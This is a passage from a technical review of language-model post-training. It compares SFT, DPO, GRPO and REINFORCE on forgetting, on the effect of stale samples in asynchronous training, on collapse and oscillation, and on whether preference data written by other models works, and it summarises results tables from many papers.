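where $p$ is the model's probability for an answer without seeing the solution, and $\kappa$ is the probability that the rewriting step turns one version into the other. Repeating this moves the answers towards what the model would have written unaided. Karan and colleagues then run ordinary SFT on the result.

The table shows accuracy on the new task and average accuracy on older skills. The chemistry model is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the mathematics model is Qwen2.5-3B. On-policy self-distillation trains a model on its own samples to imitate a copy of itself that is given the expert solution.

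| Training | Chemistry, new task | Chemistry, older skills | Mathematics, new task | Mathematics, older skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 59.7% | 31.5% | 42.2% |
| SFT on expert solutions | 61.8% | 52.0% | 24.3% | 38.9% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 61.8% | 56.8% | 26.7% | 40.4% |
| GRPO | – | – | 45.7% | 41.4% |
| SFT on resampled solutions | 66.0% | 58.6% | 49.5% | 42.0% |

SFT on the resampled solutions beats GRPO by 3.8 points on the new mathematics task. Its average lead across four mathematics tests is 7.7 points, but this falls to 1.3 points without MATH500. GRPO's 31.3% on MATH500 is suspiciously low, because the test includes easier problems than the ones on which GRPO scored 45.7%. Karan and colleagues also tuned their SFT runs but kept default settings for GRPO, and GRPO had no access to the expert solutions.

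Two further experiments suggest that it matters how well the training answers match the model. With more rewriting steps, the answers moved closer to the starting model's distribution, and accuracy on chemistry also rose. Training Qwen on answers fitted to a different model, Olmo, gave worse results than every other method. The benefit was smaller on medical questions, where accuracy was 45.8% with the resampled data, 45.7% after a single rewrite and 44.8% after ordinary SFT.

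### Forgetting

Training a model on a new task can damage skills it already had (catastrophic forgetting), so a method that preserves those skills is valuable even if it teaches the new task no better. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained each model on one of three tasks: following precise instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, which involves combining given numbers to reach a target. They then tested it on the other two tasks, harder mathematics and two safety benchmarks. SFT used correct answers from Llama 3.3 70B. Their version of REINFORCE, with 0/1 rewards and no baseline, is essentially online SFT on the model's own correct answers.

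Each cell gives the gain on the new task, then the average loss on the other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss means performance on the other tasks improved on average.

| Model and task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
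| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

REINFORCE caused almost as little forgetting as GRPO, so GRPO's negative weights can't be what protects older skills. The KL penalty can't be either, because removing it from GRPO made little difference, except for Llama models on IFEval.

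*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested all four combinations of on-policy sampling and negative examples, using Qwen 2.5 3B on a chemistry question set. GRPO and REINFORCE with 0/1 rewards trained on the model's own samples, while SFT and SimPO trained on fixed answers. Only GRPO and SimPO used negative examples. GRPO and REINFORCE had similar trade-offs between learning and forgetting, and forgot less than the other two. SimPO behaved much like SFT. Both papers therefore reject a proposal by Lai and colleagues (2025) that reinforcement learning forgets less because of how it weights good and bad answers.

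The result for GRPO and REINFORCE is partly guaranteed, because the baseline doesn't change the average update on fresh samples. Comparing SimPO with SFT is a more informative test of the penalty on wrong answers. But SimPO's wrong answers came from another model, and penalties are least useful on answers that the policy rarely gives. The experiment would be more convincing if the fixed dataset contained the model's own wrong answers.

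Shenfeld and colleagues explain forgetting by how far training moves the model on the new task. A task usually has many correct solutions, some much closer than others to what the model already does. Suppose B and C are both correct in the three-answer example. Filtering the model's own samples gives B 75% and C 25%, with a KL divergence of 0.92 from the starting model. Imitating an expert who always writes C also makes the model fully correct, but the divergence is 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that filtering a model's samples always gives the closest distribution that is fully correct. Under further conditions, which neural networks don't generally meet, repeated policy-gradient steps also end at the closest correct policy.

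One experiment trained a small network to label images of digits as odd or even, where any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number. The network had also learned to classify clothing, so its accuracy on clothing measured forgetting. The KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across methods. SFT on labels chosen to minimise that divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the SFT loss itself isn't the source of the extra forgetting. The relationship was weaker for language models, where KL divergence explained 71% of the variation.

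Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. When they trained Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU, SFT on its own initial samples produced a smaller KL divergence than SFT on the 70B model's answers (39.3 against 48.4), but reduced its performance on other skills more (by 34.6 points against 28.9). *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports a similar mismatch using another measure of distance. Two training runs moved a model almost equally far, but it kept 83% of its earlier performance after one and 95% after the other.

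SFT on the model's initial samples did surprisingly poorly, since filtering those samples should give the correct distribution closest to the initial model. A likely reason is that the model trained twice on at most five samples per prompt, so it learned accidental details of wording that would have averaged out over fresh samples. Chen and colleagues found that drawing new samples at the start of each epoch removed most of the forgetting.

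*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces forgetting mainly to expert tokens that contradict the model's confident predictions. Such tokens hardly ever occur in the model's own samples. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simple classifier that training on correct demonstrations can still cause forgetting, because learning their style shifts the boundary between right and wrong answers.

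Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, a policy with one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task kept the old peak intact when it learned from its own samples, but began to lose it as they moved the new target further away. When the policy had only one peak, learning from its own samples caused slightly more forgetting than imitation did.

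### Where positive-only training falls short

Online SFT protects older skills about as well as GRPO, but it can learn new ones much more slowly. On Countdown, Chen and colleagues' REINFORCE gained 7.5 points with Llama, while GRPO gained 60.4. The two methods' updates point in nearly the same direction on average, so the gap probably comes from noise and step size. Chen and colleagues drew five answers per prompt, and their GRPO made larger updates on prompts the model rarely solved because it divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. Shenfeld and colleagues drew 64 answers per prompt, used a version of GRPO without that division, and found similar results for the two methods. Chen and colleagues list one default learning rate per model, so a higher rate might have helped REINFORCE.

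*Aletheia* (2026), which trains models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to judge code, finds that negative examples can matter more than fully on-policy sampling. A version of GRPO with only partly on-policy data beat fully on-policy RAFT at every size. RAFT beat SFT on fixed answers, by 13.6% for the smallest models and 8.6% for the largest. On-policy samples therefore helped even without negative examples, but they did not produce all of GRPO's gain.

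Some problems are too hard for a model to learn from its own attempts. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, there is an 85% chance that all 16 of its samples will be wrong. Online SFT then has nothing to train on, and GRPO gives every answer a weight of zero, so negative examples don't help either. Olmo-3-7B did learn from Karan and colleagues' resampled expert solutions to solve some chemistry problems that it had never solved before training, and in one case its success rate rose from zero to 67%.

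## How recent the model's samples must be

Generating new answers takes much of the time in online training, so developers would like to keep training on a batch of samples after the model has changed. If on-policy sampling explains the gains from preference tuning, reusing old samples should reduce performance. Short delays seem fairly harmless. Slightly shuffling the online data didn't hurt performance in Tang and colleagues' experiments, and PPO still worked with eight passes over each batch in one of Tajwar and colleagues' tests. Later experiments test delays of up to about a thousand updates.

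### DPO and GRPO at different refresh intervals

Lanchantin and colleagues varied $s$, the number of updates between refreshes of the sampling model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two tasks. For maths problems, a program checked the final answer, and each DPO pair combined a random correct answer with a random wrong one. For 1,000 real user requests, a reward model picked the best and worst samples. They also ran GRPO, always on fresh samples. GRPO weights each answer by its reward relative to its group's average.

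The maths columns show accuracy. The AlpacaEval 2.0 results are length-corrected win rates judged by GPT-4-1106, and the ArenaHard results are scores judged by GPT-4o.

| Method | $s$ | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | ∞ | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
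| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

On maths, refreshing the samples every 100 updates ($s=100$) was enough to get the full benefit of online training. On user requests, $s=100$ was unstable. $s=10$ nearly matched online DPO on AlpacaEval but got only about 40% of online DPO's gain over offline DPO on ArenaHard. When the two judges were swapped, $s=10$ came within 2 points of online DPO on both benchmarks, so the ArenaHard shortfall may be partly due to the judge.

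On the maths task, moving from offline to online DPO added 3 to 5 points, while replacing online DPO with GRPO changed each score by less than 1 point. On user requests, DPO led by 7.9 points on one benchmark and GRPO by 3.9 on the other. So neither loss has a consistent advantage once the samples are recent. GRPO's group size mattered more than the choice of loss on Math500, where GRPO scored 55.7% with four answers per prompt and 58.1% with eight. But both losses penalise worse answers, so the experiment can't show whether a penalty is necessary.

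Adding an SFT term to online or semi-online DPO did not improve results on maths. Lanchantin and colleagues explain that the chosen answers lost little probability in these runs, so there was little decline for the term to correct.

The maths comparison is confounded because the online and semi-online DPO runs refreshed the reference model along with the samples, while the offline run kept it fixed. Some of the gain may therefore come from a weaker constraint on the policy. But the user-request runs all kept the reference fixed, and offline DPO trailed by even more there, so the confound can't explain the whole pattern.

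### Which losses tolerate stale samples

In asynchronous training, some processors generate answers while others train on answers from a slightly older model. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured how well different losses work as the samples get older. A 410-million-parameter Pythia model generated $N$ batches of TL;DR summaries at a time and was then updated $N$ times, so $N$ plays the same role as $s$. A larger reward model stood in for human judgement.

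PPO did best with $N=1$, almost as well with $N=2$, and worse as $N$ grew further. Its win rate at a given KL divergence hardly changed, so stale samples mainly slowed it down. PPO was the best loss on fresh samples, but at $N=64$, when the model wrote new answers only four times in the whole run, only online DPO still learned a reasonable amount.

DPO trained on two answers per prompt and PPO on only one, which could have explained DPO's advantage with older samples. Noukhovitch and colleagues tested this with best-of-2 SFT, which also draws two answers but trains only on the better one. It lost much of its performance as the samples got older, which suggests that DPO was helped by contrasting the two answers.

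Stale samples hurt larger policies less. With a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, even the $N=64$ run finished close to the best result. Enlarging the reward model did not have this effect. A delay of one step caused no measurable loss in performance. Llama 3.1 8B reached a win rate of 57.2% with both synchronous and asynchronous online DPO, and the asynchronous run took 38% less time. On GSM8K, a 1-billion-parameter model solved 52.6% of the problems after asynchronous training and 52.2% after synchronous training, and the asynchronous run took 41% less time.

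Policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO have particular trouble with old samples. To correct exactly for the change in policy, they would have to weight each answer by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. That ratio is a product over tokens, so if every token in a 500-token answer becomes 1% more likely, the answer's weight is about 145, compared with about 0.007 if every token becomes 1% less likely. A few answers then dominate the update and make it noisy. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a fall in the effective number of samples reliably predicts this noise. Lowering the learning rate when that number fell, and adjusting the baseline, kept training stable with samples 128 steps old.

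Results conflict on how well GRPO works with older samples when there is little or no correction for their age. *Part II* (2025), which describes the ROLL Flash training system, found that asynchronous GRPO performed about as well as synchronous training at asynchrony ratios of 2 and 8. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), average accuracy fell for GRPO and two related methods as the number of updates per batch of samples rose from 4 to 16. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) found standard GRPO unusable with a 50-step delay, although training with the paper's own losses worked at that delay without clipping or importance weights.

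### Why GRPO collapses on old samples

One reason for the conflict is that a delay counted in updates doesn't show how far the policy has moved. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, bound the error that stale samples add to an update. If the samples are $k$ updates old and the learning rate is $\eta$, then

$$\text{error}\le C\,k\,\eta,$$

where $C$ depends on the model and the setup. Doubling the delay should therefore be about as risky as doubling the learning rate. They tested this by training Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on maths, and both sizes gave the same pattern.

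| Updates between refreshes | $\eta=10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-7}$ | $2\times10^{-7}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | collapse | collapse | stable | stable |
| 16 | collapse | collapse | collapse | stable |
| 32 | collapse | collapse | collapse | collapse |
| Updates before collapse | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Every run was stable when the interval multiplied by the learning rate was at most $1.6\times10^{-6}$, and every run collapsed when it was $3.2\times10^{-6}$ or above. In the runs that collapsed, the time to collapse depended only on the learning rate. A lower rate can therefore delay a collapse without preventing it, and a short experiment may end while an unstable run is still improving.

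The Llama threshold doesn't carry over to other setups. In *Probe the Harness*, Pan (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K with a refresh every 64 updates. The product was 40 times that threshold, yet uncorrected GRPO ended its 100 updates at 74% to 78% accuracy. With a refresh every 96 updates, accuracy fell to between 10% and 28%. Truncated importance sampling, which weights each token by the probability ratio and caps the weight at 2, kept accuracy at 76% to 79% on the same schedule.

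In the failing runs, the clip had no effect because the software computed the ratio against probabilities the learner had just recalculated, instead of those the sampler had recorded, so the ratio was always 1. Pan had originally taken these runs for PPO-style training with a working clip. In a second setup, an error made training reuse its first batch for 33 updates, which drove the reward under truncated importance sampling to zero. With a new batch for every update, the reward reached 0.70. The usual logs looked normal in both cases, so some published failures on stale data may also be software errors.

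In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) traced the collapse to particular updates. Standard GRPO would refresh its samples 1,024 times over their runs of 4,096 updates, but they refreshed them only four times. With the usual clip, accuracy levelled off early because more and more tokens fell outside the permitted range and stopped contributing to the updates. With a much looser clip, the model learned quickly and then collapsed.

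The damage came from answers that had scored below their group's average. If training has made one token in such an answer 10,000 times less likely than when the model wrote it, the current model hardly ever reaches the tokens after it. But GRPO uses only each token's own ratio, so a later token with a ratio of 0.9 still gets nearly its full penalty. Ignoring these later tokens prevented the collapse, but ignoring only the very unlikely tokens didn't. To prevent it, Tian and colleagues drop a below-average answer entirely once any of its tokens becomes that unlikely. With this rule, four refreshes matched or beat standard GRPO on four of five models, and training ran about 1.5 times as fast.

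Penalizing the worse answer in a pair is thus dangerous when samples are stale, much as Huo and colleagues found for fixed datasets. But removing the penalty doesn't solve the problem, since best-of-2 SFT, which has no penalty, did badly in Noukhovitch and colleagues' test. DPO may tolerate stale samples because it gives a pair less weight as the model learns to separate the two answers, which limits the penalty.

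### A case where older samples help

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, analyse a positive-only method in which stale samples can speed up learning. The method is REINFORCE without a baseline, with new samples only every $S$ updates. At $S=1$ it is ordinary on-policy REINFORCE. With a larger $S$, each stage moves the policy towards a fixed target,

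$$\tilde\pi_b(y)=\frac{\pi_b(y)\,r(y)}{J(\pi_b)},$$

where $\pi_b$ is the policy that wrote the samples, $r(y)$ is an answer's average reward and $J(\pi_b)$ is the policy's average reward. Suppose the model gives answer B 30% of the time, and B earns 1 while all other answers earn 0.5. Fitting the target exactly doubles B's odds in every stage, so B rises to 46%, then 63%, then 77%.

They prove that the policy converges to the best answer for any fixed $S$, provided that the number of refreshes keeps growing. The remaining gap in reward eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, where $T$ is the total number of updates, whatever the value of $S$. Staleness affects only the early phase. If $d$ is the gap at the start of a stage, the stage's improvement is of the order of

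$$\min\big(\eta S d^2,\ d\big).$$

With $\eta=0.1$ and $d=0.5$, the second term dominates after about 20 updates, and further updates on the same samples add little. Near the optimum, $d$ is tiny, so all the updates in even a long stage are useful. By this account, fresh samples matter most while the policy is far from the optimum.

On-policy training can also get stuck. It changes the logit of answer $y$ in proportion to $\pi(y)\,(r(y)-J(\pi))$, so a rare answer gains slowly even if its reward is high. In one of Wang and colleagues' simulations, three answers had rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.89 and starting probabilities of 0.05%, 10% and 89.95%. At first, the second-best answer's logit rose about 16 times as fast as the best answer's, so the policy moved towards the second-best answer and took a long time to leave it. A fully fitted stage avoids this problem because it multiplies each answer's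 odds according to reward alone.

If the best of $K$ answers starts with a small probability $x$, on-policy training needs at least on the order of $x^{-(K-1)}$ updates. A suitable $S$ on the order of $1/x$ reduces this to about $x^{-1}\ln(1/x)$. With three answers and $x=0.001$, the number of updates falls from about a million to about 7,000, ignoring constant factors. Adding a baseline to on-policy training wouldn't produce this reduction, because it doesn't change the average update.

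The proofs assume a separate logit for each answer, positive rewards, a single best answer, a small enough learning rate and unlimited samples. The last assumption matters most for language models, since a real batch will usually miss a very rare answer and neither schedule can then learn from it. Wang and colleagues leave tests on language models to future work. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) provides some empirical support for off-policy training, as its method equals or beats GRPO on competition maths and code, but it doesn't test this mechanism.

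### Oscillation and concentration

Frequent refreshing has a risk of its own, because each new model shapes the data for the next one. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study this loop for IPO with exact preferences. Let $P(y\succ y')$ be the share of people who prefer $y$ to $y'$. Each round produces the policy

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\ \propto\ \pi_t(y)^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1-\alpha}\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac1\tau\sum_{y'}\mu_t(y')\,P(y\succ y')\Big).$$

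The sampling distribution $\mu_t$ draws a share $\lambda$ of its answers from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how closely the reference model follows the policy, from 0 (the reference is fixed) to 1 (it is replaced every round).

Oscillation can occur when preferences form a cycle. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by a share of $\tfrac12+a$. If the fixed source and the original reference are both uniform, a policy that starts close to uniform will never settle when

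$$\alpha^2+\frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\tau^2}>1.$$

With 75% majorities, a fixed reference and fully on-policy samples, this happens when $\tau$ is below about 0.14. Drawing half the samples from the fixed source lowers that limit to 0.07. If the reference follows the policy completely, the policy oscillates at any $\tau$ as long as some samples are on-policy. For any set of preferences, Chen and colleagues also guarantee convergence when

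$$\alpha+\frac{\lambda}{2\tau}\,\big\|P-\tfrac12\big\|_2<1,$$

where the norm measures how strong the preferences are overall. In the example with a fixed reference and fully on-policy samples, this requires $\tau$ above about 0.22.

When preferences are consistent, the risk is that the policy concentrates on one answer. The theorem requires strong transitivity, which means that if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C by at least as large a margin as in either comparison. Bradley-Terry preferences always satisfy this. For example, if two answers start out equally likely, 60% of people prefer the first, and $\tau=0.1$, one round of IPO raises the first answer to 73%. With a fixed reference, it stays there. If the reference follows the policy, the odds grow by a factor of 2.7 every round, and the first answer reaches 95% after three rounds and 99% after five. With more than two answers,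 on-policy sampling can widen the gaps further. Chen and colleagues find similar behaviour for DPO.

Their experiments apply these formulas to sets of four answers from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, and don't train a language model. Only 118 of the 5,042 preference sets they kept contained cycles, so concentration looks like the more common risk. Lanchantin and colleagues saw something similar in training, where the model's next-token predictions became much less varied in every online and semi-online maths run. This happened even with GRPO, whose reference model stayed fixed, so a moving reference can't be the only cause. But on the same task, online DPO with a fixed reference could collapse into very short answers, and refreshing the reference prevented this.

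Concentrating probability on one answer does little harm if that answer is correct and nobody needs another. On open-ended requests it reduces variety, and it leaves later rounds with fewer different answers to compare. Mixing in answers from a fixed source can prevent oscillation if the reference model is also anchored. But Chen and colleagues prove that if the reference model follows the policy completely and preferences are strictly consistent, all the probability still ends up on the top answer, however varied the outside answers are.

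## When answers from other models work as well or better

If DPO's gains come mainly from training on the model's own samples, it should do clearly worse when another model writes the answers. Testing this requires keeping the loss, prompts and judge fixed and changing only which model writes the answers. The results conflict and depend heavily on how good the model's own answers are.

### Changing the author and keeping the loss

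In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) ran this test on EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual chat model. The model wrote 64 answers to each of 20,000 prompts in seven languages, and a reward model scored them. Each DPO pair combined the top-scoring answer with one that scored about two standard deviations below the average. They then repeated the procedure with answers from aya-3B, a smaller model.

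When EuroLLM was trained on its own answers, its largest gain in any language was 3.6 points on EuroEval, a suite of reading, knowledge and reasoning tests. When it was trained on aya-3B's answers, its largest gain was 1.7 points, and its scores in some languages fell slightly. The table shows the average change across the seven languages for models trained on all of them at once.

| Training | EuroLLM-9B's own answers | aya-3B's answers |
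|---|---|---|
| SFT on the top-scoring answer | 0.0 | −6.8 |
| DPO | +0.4 | +0.2 |

The smaller DPO gain from aya-3B's answers fits the sampling explanation, but the difference is slight, and aya-3B's answers did better in Danish and Italian. Which model wrote the answers mattered far more under SFT. DPO avoided nearly all the damage that SFT did with the same outside answers, which is evidence that the contrastive loss matters. Weaknesses that both of aya-3B's answers share largely cancel in a DPO pair, as the flaws did in image generation, whereas SFT copies them. SFT's learning rate was also 40 times DPO's, which may account for some of the damage.

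Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gap comes from which model wrote the answers rather than from data quality. Their experiment can't separate the two, because aya-3B is also the weaker model, scoring 48.4 on the Danish tests compared with EuroLLM's 65.0. They also tried online DPO, on Danish only, and it did no better than offline DPO. They attribute this to the reward model's biases, though the online version also sampled fewer answers per prompt.

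An earlier experiment swapped preference data between two models, which helps to separate the effect of authorship from that of quality. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Llama 7B and Mistral 7B on preference data generated from their own samples and from each other's. Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval was 45.0% with its own data and 47.6% with Mistral's. Mistral's was 71.1% with its own data and 68.5% with Llama's. Both models did 2.6 points better with Mistral's data, so there is no sign that either benefited from using its own. Each score has an error of about 1.7 points, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Sharma and colleagues also normally included a stronger model's answer in every pair, so the swap probably changed only one of the two answers.

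### When a model's own answers help less

In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) compared each model's own answers with those in UltraFeedback, which come from many other models. They used the same judge, PairRM, to label both sets. They then trained each model for two rounds of DPO, using the two sets in every order and sampling the model's own answers again for each round.

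The table gives the change in the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from one round of training. The last column shows how often PairRM preferred the model's own answers to UltraFeedback's before that round.

| Model | Earlier round | Gain, own answers | Gain, UltraFeedback | Own answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | none | +9.5 | +3.1 | 62% |
| | UltraFeedback | +12.8 | +0.1 | 66% |
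| | own answers | +10.5 | +2.3 | 69% |
| Zephyr-7B | none | +5.6 | +12.7 | 40% |
| | UltraFeedback | +12.5 | +3.0 | 66% |
| | own answers | +5.5 | +8.5 | 58% |
| Phi-2 | none | −1.6 | +0.2 | 23% |
| | UltraFeedback | −1.1 | +0.5 | 25% |
| | own answers | +1.3 | +1.5 | 23% |

In the first round, Llama-3's own answers were three times as effective as UltraFeedback's, while Zephyr's were only 0.4 times as effective. After a round of training on UltraFeedback, Zephyr, like Llama-3, gained more from its own answers.

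Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, the model has learned little about the judge's preferences and rarely writes high-scoring answers, so it benefits from varied data. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, it can already produce good answers and benefits from high-quality data.

They tested this by training Zephyr on Llama-3's answers, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. Used first, these answers added 5.4 points to the length-corrected win rate, about as much as Zephyr's own answers and less than half as much as UltraFeedback's. Used after a round on UltraFeedback, they added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more UltraFeedback data and 12.5 for Zephyr's own answers. Zephyr's own answers led Llama-3's only after the length correction. The uncorrected win rates were almost equal, at 36.9% with Zephyr's answers and 37.0%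 with Llama-3's.

UltraFeedback may have helped Zephyr at first for reasons beyond its variety. Zephyr's answers started out very short, and one round on UltraFeedback more than doubled their average length. The model may mostly have learned to write fuller answers, which were rare among its own samples.

To find the boundary between the stages, Sun and colleagues imagine a target distribution $\pi_G$ that matches the judge's preferences:

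$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(\log\pi_G(y_1\mid x)-\log\pi_G(y_2\mid x)\big).$$

The better training source is the one closer to $\pi_G$. Counting wins is enough to test which source is closer, on the assumption that each source gives its own answers a higher probability than it gives the other source's answers. For each prompt, the judge compares each of two answers from the model with each of two from the dataset, making four comparisons. If the model wins more than half of all comparisons across prompts, it is in the fine-tuning stage and should train on its own answers.

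This rule picked the better source in 14 of 15 comparisons with DPO, including six on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, though some differences were under a point. It failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own answers. Sun and colleagues point out that a length-corrected comparison put those answers slightly behind UltraFeedback's. With SLiC in place of DPO, the rule was right in eight of nine cases. In the ninth, following it would have meant a drop from 28.9% to 12.7% for Llama-3, trained on UltraFeedback and then on its own answers.

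The rule measures only which source the judge prefers, not variety, so its success is weak evidence that the early stage needs variety. A model's stage also depends on the dataset and the judge, so the same model can be at different stages for different datasets.

### The quality of the chosen answer

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the quality of the chosen answers matters most, whoever writes them. Suppose the chosen and rejected answers come independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$. They show that the policy that minimises the DPO loss is then

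$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If $\beta=1$ and the rejected answers come from the reference model, this is $\pi_w$, so DPO imitates the chosen answers. Pan and colleagues infer that DPO can't be expected to go far beyond their quality. But $\beta$ is usually much smaller. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, the rejected answers come from it, and the better answer makes up 60% of the chosen ones. With $\beta=1$, DPO trains the model to give the better answer 60% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, the figure rises to 98%, so the model's answers are much better on average than the chosen ones.

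One set of experiments used a reward model to rank five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT with DPO on different pairs of those answers. Before DPO, the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 12.7%. When the rejected answer was always the worst of the five, replacing a low-ranked chosen answer with the best one raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen answer was always the best, varying the rejected answer only changed the win rate between 33.6% and 36.5%.

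Improving the chosen answer also widens the quality gap between it and the rejected answer, so Pan and colleagues varied the two separately. Better chosen answers added 7 to 9 points when the gaps were similar, while a wider gap added only about 1 point when the chosen answers were identical.

They also found that when on-policy rejected answers made up 10% of the data, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% with good chosen answers, and from 25.8% to 27.7% with poor ones. The 4.9-point gain is larger than any they got by changing the quality of the rejected answer, so it seems to matter whether the model itself would write that answer.

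Their result on online DPO covers only the case where the chosen answers are fixed and the current model writes the rejected ones. For small $\beta$, the gradient is approximately

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}\approx\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(\mathcal L_{\mathrm{SFT}}+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\Big),$$

where $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the SFT loss on the chosen answers. The penalty on the model's own samples averages to zero, as it does in linear SPIN. In the matching experiment on UltraFeedback, this form of online DPO reached 37.6% and SFT on the chosen answers 35.8%. Zhang and colleagues cite the theorem as showing that online DPO in general reduces to SFT, which goes too far. In ordinary online DPO the current model writes both answers and a judge decides which one to penalise, so the penalty doesn't cancel.

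### Learning from two weaker models

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) give the clearest evidence that a model can become better than the chosen answers it trains on. They started from the same Tülu model as Pan and colleagues and used DPO to train it to prefer answers from Qwen 2.5 3B over answers from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They always treated the larger model's answer as the better one, without using a judge to check the pairs.

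| Preference data | Average on 11 benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None (Tülu-3-8B-SFT) | 57.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B preferred to 0.5B | 59.3 | 15.8 |
| Qwen 3B preferred to 1.5B | 63.4 | 36.1 |
| Tülu 3's own preference dataset | 63.0 | 32.8 |

Tülu 3's dataset uses answers from models as large as 72 billion parameters, with GPT-4o as the judge. Answers from the small Qwen models worked as well, although the 3B model that wrote the chosen answers scores only 17.8 on AlpacaEval. Chosen answers from the 1.5B model also helped, even though that model averages 11 points less than Tülu.

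DPO can improve a model using answers from weaker models, even when SFT on the chosen answers makes it worse. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks before this training. DPO on answers from weaker models raised the average to 64.5, while SFT on the same chosen answers lowered it to 56.1.

In a small experiment, DPO pushed a model far beyond its training examples. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct originally wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, because the model learned to add headings and didn't stop at three. That many headings would make a real chatbot unusable, so the two answers in a pair need to differ in a way worth exaggerating.

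Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear classifier. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosine similarities between the ideal classifier and the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. The useful part of the signal is

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2),$$

which depends on the difference between the teachers and not on how good either one is. Training helps if this outweighs any teacher errors that reinforce the student's own, and with many dimensions it usually does.

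They also trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. The gain grew with the gap in quality until the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Raising the quality of the chosen answers helped until they were about as good as the student's own. This may partly reconcile these results with those of Pan and colleagues, whose lower-ranked chosen answers may have been worse than their student's own.

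Two of the pairings hurt performance. In both, the chosen answers came from the 72B model and the rejected ones from another strong model. The student became less likely to produce either answer, though both were far better than its own. Tang and colleagues got similarly disappointing results with pairs from a strong policy.

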